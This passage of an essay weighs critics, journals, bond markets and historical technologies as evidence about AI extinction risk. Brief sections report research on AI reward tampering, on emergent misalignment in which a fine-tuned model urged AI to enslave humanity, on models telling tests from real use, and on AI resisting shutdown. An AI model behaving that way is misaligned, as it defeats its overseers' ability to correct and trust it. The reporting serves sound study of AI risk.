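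One good critic might not have changed his mind. By his own account, he had already found a new extinction risk himself, and his mind "found reasons to keep" his old plans. He wrote this about ten years later, after changing sides, and was using his younger self to teach a lesson. The story is good evidence of how an intelligent person can misuse the weakness of his opponents, but it isn't evidence that the writer's later view of AI is right.

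### How much depended on a few people

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up AI. Over the next few years he became convinced that a superintelligence could easily be hostile or indifferent to people, and the institute turned to that problem. It is now MIRI, which wants a moratorium. An organisation central to the opposition therefore began by supporting acceleration, and its position changed largely because Yudkowsky changed his mind.

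A small number of people had a great deal of influence on what followed:

- Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and later wrote *Superintelligence*.
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009. He became a major donor to work on AI risk and helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letters of 2015 and 2023 and the Statement on Superintelligence.
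- Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015.
- Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012. By 2016 he had changed his mind about much of it, and the foundation he helped to run, Open Philanthropy, became the field's largest donor. Most of its money came from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

If Tallinn had never read those essays, or Karnofsky had kept to his first opinion, there might have been fewer letters and fewer salaried researchers, and the work might have started later, but AI would not have been any safer.

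The basic worry depended much less on these people. Turing expressed it in 1951, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about machines with badly chosen purposes in 1960, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge warned of superhuman intelligence in 1993. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became much more worried after seeing what the language models of 2022 and 2023 could do. Both men could draw on arguments that others had already made, so their concern wasn't wholly independent. But ChatGPT would still have existed without Yudkowsky, and somebody would probably have asked where it was leading.

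The number of critics was much more informative in 2026 than in 2005. If history were rerun from 1990, the number of people working full time on AI risk in 2005 might be zero or twenty, depending on a few careers and donations, and it might well be the same whether or not the danger was real. An observer in 2005 shouldn't have concluded much from finding a handful of critics or none. By 2026 there were hundreds of critics in many countries and institutions, and removing any one of them would have had little effect on the overall opposition.

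Critics who share funders are still less independent than they look, because their number partly reflects the funders' budgets.

### The missing case for acceleration

The forecaster Nuño Sempere made a similar complaint in 2023. He argued that people had put much more work into arguments for AI risk than into arguments against it, so a newcomer would meet a polished case for risk and a rough case against it. She should allow for this before deciding which is stronger.

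Suppose two equally good cases start as rough sketches. Forty people spend ten years improving one, answering objections and finding better examples, while two people work on the other at weekends. After ten years, the first will look much better to almost anybody, but that would be a poor reason to think it true. Anyone who uses the mirror argument should ask whether good replies to the case for AI risk are missing because few people have worked on them.

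Unequal effort may also have an innocent explanation. People may have started out undecided, found the case for risk stronger, and worked on it for that reason, in which case the imbalance is itself some evidence for that case. Hardly anybody writes books rebutting astrology's critics, for example, and astronomers don't need to make allowance for that. To tell the two explanations apart, an observer would have to know what people thought before they joined the field and what their funders would have paid for.

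AI companies have much more money than the charities that worry about them, and could have paid for good replies. But for a long time they had little need to, because a company can build its product without winning a philosophical argument, at least until a government threatens to stop it. Their lack of replies in 2015 was therefore weak evidence that no good reply existed.

Matthew Barnett, now of Mechanize, noticed that effective altruists had hardly developed a case for acceleration and asked them why. He thought some of their own principles supported one. Many of them want as many happy beings as possible to exist, whatever their species. Conscious AI systems could exist in enormous numbers, so speeding up AI might be good by that standard. If AI replaced humanity, the future would still contain minds, unlike the future after an asteroid strike. He added that people alive now could die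 of old age while waiting for medicine that advanced AI might bring.

Several people answered him:

- One said that few effective altruists were committed to maximising happiness in so strict a form.
- Another estimated that getting AI a year earlier would increase the resources available in the very long run by only one part in ten billion, so its direct benefit was tiny beside anything that affected how well the transition went.
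- A third argued that the change would probably be irreversible. Raising the chance of an excellent future by 2 per cent was worth far more, he thought, than reaching one ten years sooner.

Barnett replied that people were comparing the short-term benefits of acceleration with the long-term benefits of safety work, when the effects of either might last or fade. He objected to the point about irreversibility on the grounds that the same caution would have delayed the Industrial Revolution. His opponents' answers were reasonable, but nobody had worked out several of them in detail, as one would expect if few people had pressed them on the question before.

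One person suggested an explanation called the "curse of cryonics". Some problems are important but so strange that only unusual people notice them. Those people also notice other strange problems that seem even more important, and work on those instead. If that is what happened, most of the advocates Barnett was looking for were busy with AI safety and had not been silenced or persuaded.

Even a complete case of the kind Barnett wanted wouldn't show that people are likely to survive. Much of it concerns how bad it would be if AI replaced them. Someone could accept every step and still put the chance of human extinction at 50 per cent. The absence of such a case therefore doesn't support the mirror argument, which is about the size of the risk.

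A practical answer to Pigliucci's "so what?" is to pay people to become the missing critics. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. One of the two first prizes went to Quintin Pope, for an attack on the analogy between AI training and evolution. The other went to three writers who argued that financial markets weren't expecting AI to transform the world, for good or ill, within thirty years. Open Philanthropy had funded work on AI risk for years, and it obtained these two serious challenges to its own assumptions for a small part of its budget. This suggests that such challenges had been scarce partly because few people had offered to pay for them.

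## The silence of academic journals and financial markets

A single letter or early death can determine whether a field has a particular critic. Academic journals and financial markets should depend less on chance, because both reward anyone who finds something others have missed. A scientist can make her name by publishing evidence of a new danger, and a trader can make money by noticing it first. Some people therefore argue that if AI acceleration were very risky, journals or market prices would show signs of it.

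The economist Tyler Cowen has made both arguments. In a November 2023 column that Advisor Perspectives republished, he wrote that the pessimists lacked the kind of "extensive body of peer-reviewed research" that supports arguments about climate change. He said they were asking people to stop a major technology on the basis of very little confirmed research, and he thought people might call this pseudo-science in another context. He added that the risk of doom did not show up in market prices.

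Cowen thought AI was more likely to lower the total risk to humanity than to raise it, because better science would help with dangers such as new diseases. But he admitted that nobody has a scientific way to measure the net effect. His optimism therefore had no more peer-reviewed support than the pessimism he was criticising.

### Uncertainty and safety

Scott Alexander had attacked an essay from earlier in 2023 in which Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology, as nobody foresaw those of fire or the printing press, and that people should go ahead anyway. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander reduced this to the claim that we have no idea what will happen, so it will be fine. He argued that if astronomers spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth, not knowing what it would do would be no reason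 to relax.

Alexander looked for a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind, and rejected three:

- **No invention has ever killed everyone, so this one probably won't.** Someone could just as well reply that more intelligent human species have always wiped out the ones before them. Nobody has shown which comparison is the right one.
- **Extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes.** Anyone can lengthen the list by dividing the harmless outcomes more finely, and this doesn't make extinction less likely.
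- **Nobody has proved the danger, so we should assume there is none.** Early in the coronavirus epidemic, doctors found no study showing that the virus spread between people and told the public not to worry. No study had shown that it didn't spread, either.

Alexander's third answer also weakens Cowen's later complaint about journals, since a lack of papers means little if nobody has done the research. But the starship example doesn't support any particular estimate of the danger. Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 per cent, and a person could accept everything he wrote about uncertainty and still think 3 per cent more reasonable.

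### What researchers have published

Cowen was right in 2023 that the literature was small, but it did exist. In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* in the peer-reviewed *AI Magazine*. They imagined a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that sends this number to an AI as its reward. The AI can't tell from experience whether its reward depends on the number on the box or on whatever the camera sees. A capable enough AI would find out by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. It would then have a reason to use more and more resources to make sure people never took the paper away. The argument depends on several assumptions about how the AI learns and plans, and Cohen and his colleagues list them so critics can see what they would have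 to reject.

In *The AI Dilemma*, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in December 2024, the economist Charles Jones asked how much danger people should accept in return for growth. In one example, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. On one common assumption about how much people value extra income, they should keep using AI for about 40 years and accept roughly a one in three chance of extinction. If they are somewhat more averse to risk, they should accept a far smaller chance.

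In an experiment that *Nature* published in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, for example by recommending that AI enslave humanity. The original model almost never gave such answers. The experiment is good evidence that training can change a model in ways its developers don't intend, but it doesn't show that such a model could overpower anyone.

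More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. It is the closest thing AI has to the official assessments of climate science. They judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently but were improving in relevant ways, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was. They also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. Five months after the report came out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

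By 2026 scholars were no longer neglecting extreme risk from AI, but Cowen's comparison with climate change still had some force. Climate scientists can measure warming and check their models against the past. Research on AI supports some steps in the argument for extinction risk, but nobody has measured the probability that the whole argument is correct.

### Slow journals and separate departments

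Betley and colleagues first posted their results online in February 2025, eleven months before *Nature* published them. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the meantime. A year's delay can span several generations of AI models. Journals would publish nothing about a new model in its first year, even if it were dangerous.

Someone who searched only journals would miss much of the research, because computer scientists prefer to publish at conferences, which also have peer review. In 2021, for example, a leading conference accepted a proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that in many simple environments, most goals give an AI a reason to keep its options open, which includes not letting anyone switch it off.

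The complete case for AI risk also spans several disciplines. A computer scientist can judge whether a model is likely to deceive its makers, but not whether it could take over a power grid. Economists usually take the probability of disaster as given and ask what to do about it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for instance, concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety, though it acknowledges that its results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk. An article that made the whole argument would need referees who understood all of these subjects, and an editor might reasonably decide that it was outside her journal's scope.

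Journals cover individual steps in the argument that AI is dangerous much better than they cover the whole argument. If dozens of teams had tried to make AI models deceive people and published their failures, that would be good evidence of safety. The lack of an article arguing that AI will probably kill everyone is not good evidence, because journals would be very unlikely to print one even if it were true.

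### Cowen's challenge to investors

Traders can act on their views without a referee's approval. In his 2023 column, Cowen wrote that people who expected AI to end the world could profit by betting on falling share prices, but that almost none of the pessimists he asked had changed their investments. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he told worriers to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on "out-of-the-money puts". A put is the right to sell shares at a fixed price. It is out of the money when that price is below the current one, so these puts are cheap and pay only if the market falls a long way. Cowen suspected that worriers didn't buy them because, deep down, they didn't expect things to be that bad.

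The journalist Tom Chivers thought AI would most likely make the economy boom but might kill everyone. Betting against shares would lose money in a boom and be pointless if everyone died. Cowen replied that many bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include a period of panic in which the owner of a put option could sell it at a profit before anybody died.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias took Chivers's side. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026), he recalled that the investment advice he had heard from AI safety advocates was mostly bullish. They had told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off, and to get a job at Anthropic, which he didn't do but which would have paid off too. Safety advocates believe that AI will transform the world and that this might lead to extinction. The first belief matters most to an investor, and optimists share it. In the stock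 market, the opposite of a safety advocate is somebody who thinks AI is a bubble. Yglesias did find it a little embarrassing that the safety advocates' view was so hard to tell apart from optimism.

A rough calculation suggests that Cowen's test is weak. Suppose a put costs $100 and pays $5,000 if the market halves within a year, so that it breaks even if the chance of such a crash is 2 per cent. A worrier puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent a year, and thinks a third of such disasters would start with a crash that left her time to spend the money. If she otherwise agrees with the market, she should put the chance of a crash at about 2.33 per cent, which makes the put worth about $117 to her. But sellers of such options usually charge extra, as insurers do, and that could easily cancel the $17 gain. Cowen's challenge is fair to people who expect a long public panic before the end,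 but it has little force against someone who, like Chivers, expects a boom and perhaps a sudden disaster.

### Why growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

Share prices are hard to interpret because hopes of a boom raise them and fears of extinction lower them. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked for a price that both would push the same way. They were the three writers who shared a first prize from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, proposed the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know.)

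Their argument starts from an ordinary decision about saving. Suppose Lena could lend $100 for a year, and ignore inflation.

1. Extra money is worth less to her the more she has. If she will be spending 30 per cent more next year, an extra dollar then is worth only 1/1.3 as much to her as a dollar today.
2. She is also slightly impatient, and wants 1 per cent more in return for waiting a year.
3. In normal times she expects her spending to grow by 1 per cent. She will lend only if she gets back at least $100 × 1.01 × 1.01, or about $102.
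4. If she expects AI to raise her spending by 30 per cent, she wants $100 × 1.30 × 1.01, or about $131. She will be rich next year anyway, so she has little reason to save now.
5. If she expects normal growth but a 10 per cent chance that everybody will be dead, the repayment is useless to her one time in ten. She wants $102 / 0.9, or about $113.

If most people think like Lena, few will lend at 2 per cent and many will want to borrow, so the rate has to rise until enough people are willing to lend. The three economists' longer paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), uses the same assumptions to calculate a real interest rate of 2 per cent when growth is 1 per cent, and 31 per cent when growth is 30 per cent.

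They also tested this against forecasts and bond yields from many countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. If that held for changes far outside their data, growth of 30 per cent would add about 15 points, which would still be extraordinary. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates.

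The evidence that people invest less in their future when they expect to die sooner comes from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings don't show that bond traders would react the same way to a danger many of them haven't thought about.

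### How high real rates are

In March 2026 the American government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of about 2.75 per cent, which Basil Halperin called the highest in 20 or 25 years but well within historical norms in an interview (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). By 23 November it had risen to 3.19 per cent, and the ten-year rate was 2.78 per cent, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. In January 2000, when hardly anyone was thinking about superintelligence, the ten-year rate reached 4.41 per cent.

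AI may have contributed to the rise in rates. Halperin thought companies borrowing to build data centres were probably already pushing them up. But most explanations have been more ordinary. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributed the increase up to August mostly to an inflation shock, and by November investors were almost certain the central bank would raise its rate the following month.

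Halperin thinks current interest rates rule out only the most extreme expectations of growth. If investors were confident that growth of 30 per cent would arrive within 20 or 30 years, rates ought to be far higher than 3 per cent. Growth of 5 per cent would be astounding by recent standards, but he thinks it would be hard to detect in rates.

### Reasons to distrust the bond market

Prices are informative because people who notice a mistake can profit by correcting it, but nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a companion to the 2023 post, pointed out that no fund would pay an analyst to find out whether the chance of doom was 1 or 10 per cent just so that its clients could decide whether to spend their savings. Chow and his colleagues' partial answer was that a trader could bet on real rates rising and profit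 once other investors became worried. Like Cowen's puts, this works only if investors become worried well before the disaster.

There may also be too few informed traders to move the price. In 2023 most professional investors had probably never studied the case for AI risk, and if so, the calm of the bond market mainly reflected their inattention. By 2026 people with strong views about AI had large sums to invest. Cowen reports that one AI-oriented hedge fund, Situational Awareness, lost $35 billion in two weeks of July. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had left OpenAI and written at length about the dangers of superintelligence. But even $35 billion is little more than a thousandth of the US government debt market.

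Bond investors do seem to notice AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell around these dates by more than chance would easily explain, and by over a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected human-level AI sooner. Lena's reasoning implies that rates should have risen around those releases.

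In a simple model, this would mean that the average release led investors to expect slower growth or to think an extreme outcome such as extinction less likely. Andrews and Farboodi consider the implied changes surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. For example, good news about AI might make government debt safer by improving the government's expected finances, or it might enrich wealthy households that save much of what they gain.

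Uncertainty about the future can also lower interest rates, although the simple model suggests that it explains very little of this fall. Suppose Lena thinks AI is equally likely to double her spending or to halve it by taking her job. Her spending would rise by 25 per cent on average, but a dollar would be worth so much more to her if she were poor that she would lend $100 even if she got back only $81. The effects of good and bad prospects on an interest rate can therefore cancel out.

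The economist Caleb Maresca has built a model in which AI mostly enriches people who own risky assets such as shares. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Maresca (2025) had earlier found that expecting such AI could push rates up considerably, because households would compete to build up wealth before it arrived. If one economist can reach both results by changing his assumptions, the level of interest rates is weak evidence of how fast investors expect the economy to grow.

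Interest rates are more informative about extinction, but only when the danger is large and close. Suppose investors thought there was an even chance of extinction within ten years. By Lena's reasoning, that belief alone should add about 7 percentage points to the ten-year real rate, which was under 3 per cent in November. Unless something else was holding the rate down by a similar amount, investors as a group did not think extinction was that likely.

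A 10 per cent chance of extinction within 30 years would add only about 0.35 of a percentage point to the 30-year rate. The St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) gives that rate as 2.52 per cent in February 2026. By late November it had risen by almost twice that 0.35 of a point, for reasons that probably had little to do with extinction. Ines Marten, the imaginary professor who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, therefore could not tell from the bond market whether investors agreed with her.

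## What the record of other technologies shows

Nobody yet knows how dangerous AI acceleration is, but people do know how leaded petrol turned out. For an older technology, an onlooker can look up who objected at the time and compare that with what happened. Each case then belongs in one of four cells:

| | Great harm | Little harm found |
|---|---|---|
| Strong opposition | Leaded petrol, 1924–26 | Genetically modified crops; recombinant DNA |
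| Little opposition | Leaded petrol, 1926–65; CFCs; thalidomide in West Germany | Zips, ballpoint pens and countless others |

If premise 1 had no exceptions, the bottom left cell would be empty.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley of General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engines from knocking and let them run faster. Doctors already knew lead was a poison, and Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, describe how quickly people objected. In October 1922, before the petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of a serious menace to public health. He expected lead dust to hang near the ground in busy streets. One official proposed experiments, but the head of the division responsible for them refused because they might take a year. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont, which was to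 make the additive, about the danger, Midgley replied that nobody had experimental data but that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the additive. By June 1924 the contract let the company comment on the results before publication. Two months later the newly formed Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, gained the right to approve the results.

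That October, five of the 49 workers at a plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within days, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that the danger to the public seemed remote.

Leaded petrol had serious critics at the conference the Surgeon General called in May 1925. The strongest was Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, who predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everybody would be using the petrol before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, one of the country's foremost authorities on lead, agreed. A factory might control its own conditions, she said, "but how are you going to control the whole country?"

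Most public health experts did not join them, because they wanted proof of harm before a ban. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that leaded petrol had been on sale for 27 months, long enough for some poisonings to have come to light. This argument from silence depended on doctors recognising the poisonings. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) quotes Henderson's testimony that 999 ordinary doctors out of 1,000 would fail to recognise a slight case of poisoning from inhaled lead. With so few doctors able to recognise such cases, health officials would have heard almost nothing whether or not the petrol was poisoning people.

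Some experts who publicly supported leaded petrol had private doubts. Hayhurst, who was secretly a consultant to Ethyl, told a government official that he could quite agree with a colleague who thought lead had no business in the human body. But he feared that progress could not continue under such restrictions "if we are to survive among the nations". Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who did his research for Ethyl, wrote in confidence that he was convinced there was some hazard.

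Ethyl suspended sales after the conference, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of eminent scientists. The committee compared 252 men, most of them drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It warned that wider use over a longer time might give a different result, and asked for the research to continue at public expense. Instead, the industry paid for most of it, in Robert Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe maintained for decades that some lead in the body was natural and that people could cope with it below a certain level.

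By 1950 nearly all American petrol contained lead, and the lack of serious critics was no reason to feel reassured. Nobody had refuted Henderson's prediction that lead would accumulate slowly, since a study lasting a few months could not. Critics were scarce because they had lost an earlier decision and their opponents had then paid for the research.

The challenge came from outside the field, from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had used lead to work out the age of the Earth and kept finding his samples contaminated. In 1965 he published an estimate that the typical American's blood contained about 100 times the natural level of lead. Kehoe had been treating typical levels as natural. Patterson soon lost research money from the oil industry and the Public Health Service, and the National Research Council left him off its panel on airborne lead.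 According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not rely on the panel's 1972 report because too many contributors had ties to the oil and lead industries.

Patterson and other critics were only partly responsible for the phase-out. As Mielke explains, lead ruins catalytic converters, which new American cars needed from 1975 to reduce other pollution. The EPA sharply cut the permitted amount of lead in January 1986. Type Investigations (2000) reported that the average level of lead in Americans' blood had fallen by more than 75 per cent since leaded petrol virtually disappeared.

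Leaded petrol did enormous harm. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that between 1976 and 1980, nearly 80 per cent of young American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The United States now recommends action at 3.5. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or roughly two and a half points each.

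Leaded petrol is a mixed case for premise 1. Serious people objected to a real danger early and for the right reasons, but anyone who counted critics after 1926 would have missed the danger. So someone who finds no critics of a technology should check whether there used to be some, and whether their objections were answered or just stopped being heard.

Midgley also helped to introduce CFCs, a family of gases for refrigerators, around 1930. They are a clearer example of great harm without opposition. They were neither poisonous nor flammable, and for more than 40 years hardly anyone saw a problem with them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would damage the ozone layer.

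### Genetically modified crops

Farmers began growing genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996, mainly soybeans that survive the weedkiller glyphosate and maize that makes its own insecticide. Opposition was fierce, particularly in Europe, where protesters tore up trial fields and the European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004.

A few scientists supplied evidence for the opposition. In 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that modified potatoes had stunted the growth of rats and weakened their immune systems. Reviewers for the Royal Society found his experiments too flawed to support any conclusion. In 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini published pictures of rats that had large tumours after eating modified maize. The journal retracted his paper a year later as inconclusive, because he had used few rats and their strain often gets tumours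 anyway.

In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a review of more than 900 publications. Its committee also compared health records from North America, where people had eaten these foods for 20 years, with those from western Europe, where people had eaten very little of them. It found no sign that the foods had changed rates of cancer, obesity, diabetes, autism or allergies. It also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, though weeds that had evolved resistance to glyphosate were a serious problem for farmers.

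More recent research raises concerns about the weedkiller, glyphosate. Dias, Rocha and Soares (2023) studied places in Brazil downstream of farms that had switched to modified soybeans, and estimated that the extra glyphosate caused about 500 infant deaths a year. Reynier and Rubin (2025) found that babies in the rural American counties best suited to modified crops were born slightly earlier and lighter after the crops arrived. Both papers infer exposure from geography rather than measuring it in people, so other changes in farming might explain some of the effect. But if they are right, the critics who worried about spraying had a point, even though those who feared that the food was poisonous were wrong.

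Opposition to genetically modified food was also far more common among the public than among scientists. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 88 per cent of members of a large American scientific society thought the food was safe to eat, against 37 per cent of the public. The case is therefore strong evidence that a popular campaign can be mistaken about a danger, but weaker evidence about what to infer when the leading researchers in a field are worried, as many of them are about AI.

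### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which could cause tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, rang to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put the experiment off.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. The signers included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the new method. They acknowledged that the risk was potential and had not been demonstrated. As far as anyone knows, other scientists complied.

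About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976.

Researchers then put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less dangerous to the mice than the virus itself. Others found that the standard laboratory strain survived poorly in the gut. The institutes relaxed the guidelines in 1979 and several times afterwards. Watson came to regret signing the letter. In 2008 Berg wrote that scientists had done countless experiments with recombinant DNA without a reported incident.

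The people who knew most about the technology raised an alarm about a danger that seems to have been small. Their alarm was reasonable, since nobody yet had the evidence and a seven-month delay did little harm. But an onlooker who took the letter as proof of a grave danger would have been wrong.

The argument that the precautions had prevented a disaster was reasonable in 1977, but it became much harder to defend as the institutes loosened the rules step by step and nothing went wrong.

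### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things generally use only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, but synthetic biologists had been working towards it for years, partly because mirror molecules can last longer in the body and might make good drugs.

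The immune system recognises many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so it might fail to detect a mirror microbe. Natural predators might be unable to digest it. Some bacteria live on light and simple chemicals, and a mirror version of one could feed itself almost anywhere.

According to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, synthetic biologists' enthusiasm for creating mirror microbes began to fade when they discussed the goal with scientists in other fields. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* suggests that nobody had properly examined the risks until then. Dozens of experts, including two Nobel laureates, spent months examining them and published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report in December 2024. They could not rule out that mirror microbes would cause lethal infections in a large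 share of plant and animal species, including humans.

The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that some of the authors had worked on creating mirror life before deciding against it. Others, such as the immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, had expertise that those researchers lacked. Medzhitov told AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, that an escape "could be devastating for the entire world".

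Scientists and officials have since taken up the warning:

- Conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025 discussed how to prevent mirror bacteria. ECOticias reports broad agreement about the danger of a living mirror microbe, and continuing debate about research at earlier stages.
- A UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two American funders said they would not pay for such work.
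- Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, followed by stronger action from governments.
- Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, advised the American government to start on laws and treaties now because they take so long.

Not everyone accepts wide restrictions on mirror-life research. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a debate that *Nature* published in September 2025 over how much research to stop. It also reports that some scientists think mirror organisms are more than ten years away. But the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make them was growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

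Before 2024, many able people in the field were working towards something that might be catastrophic, and hardly any of them objected. They hadn't examined the danger, much like Anna, the researcher who has never looked into AI risk, except that they were also building the technology. They weren't hiding doubts or copying one another's confidence. An onlooker in 2020 who assumed that the experts would have noticed such a large danger would have been relying on synthetic biologists to know immunology.

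### How often alarms are false

Many technologists think warnings about new inventions are usually wrong. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that every important new technology sets off a moral panic and that AI is the latest case. The computer scientist Andrew Ng endorsed this argument the same month, and in *Existential Risk?* (2023) he pointed to the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old fears about new things. People once said that lifts caused brain fever, that recorded sound harmed babies, and that the car was a "devil wagon" on a mission to destroy the world.

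The archive collects fears that look silly now, so it can't show how often fears are silly. Cars kill more than a million people a year, even though they did not destroy the world. The old warnings also came mostly from people who had no special knowledge of what they were warning about. Ng acknowledged that the current fears, unlike the old ones, had support from prominent scientists, and he arranged to talk to some people who held them. Andreessen conceded that people can panic about a technology that does have bad effects.

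Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, tried to check such claims systematically. They searched the literature for cases that somebody had called an unnecessary regulation or a baseless scare, and found 88. Many came from sceptics' lists, such as American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. To confirm a case as a false alarm, Hansen and Tickner required two things. A government must have acted on the suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with at least 67 per cent confidence that the risk did not exist. Their verdicts come to this:

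| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Still undecided | 32 |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 |
| The sceptics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would have created another one | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the American swine flu vaccination of 1976, warning labels on saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. Only the saccharin and irradiation alarms were really about a technology. In the swine flu case, the government vaccinated about 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them died from the vaccination.

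The number of confirmed false alarms is tiny partly because of how Hansen and Tickner define them. They put the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, among the most notorious false alarms in medicine, with the 11 cases on which no government acted. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but somebody who wants to know how far to trust a warning should count it as a false alarm. Of the 43 cases classed as real, false or unregulated, 4 (about 9 per cent) would be false alarms if none of the 11 were false, and 15 (about a third) if all were. Both calculations leave out the 32 undecided cases, which include genetically modified crops and mobile phones.

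Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the review could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated harm, for example because it sometimes treated deliberately cautious official assumptions as measurements. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Even so, sceptics had chosen these cases as examples of needless fear, and many of the risks, such as acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, were real.

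Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* summarises an earlier count by the sociologist Allan Mazur, who judged 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 with a generation's hindsight. Eighteen of the health warnings proved valid and 13 did not. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government agencies or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was valid.

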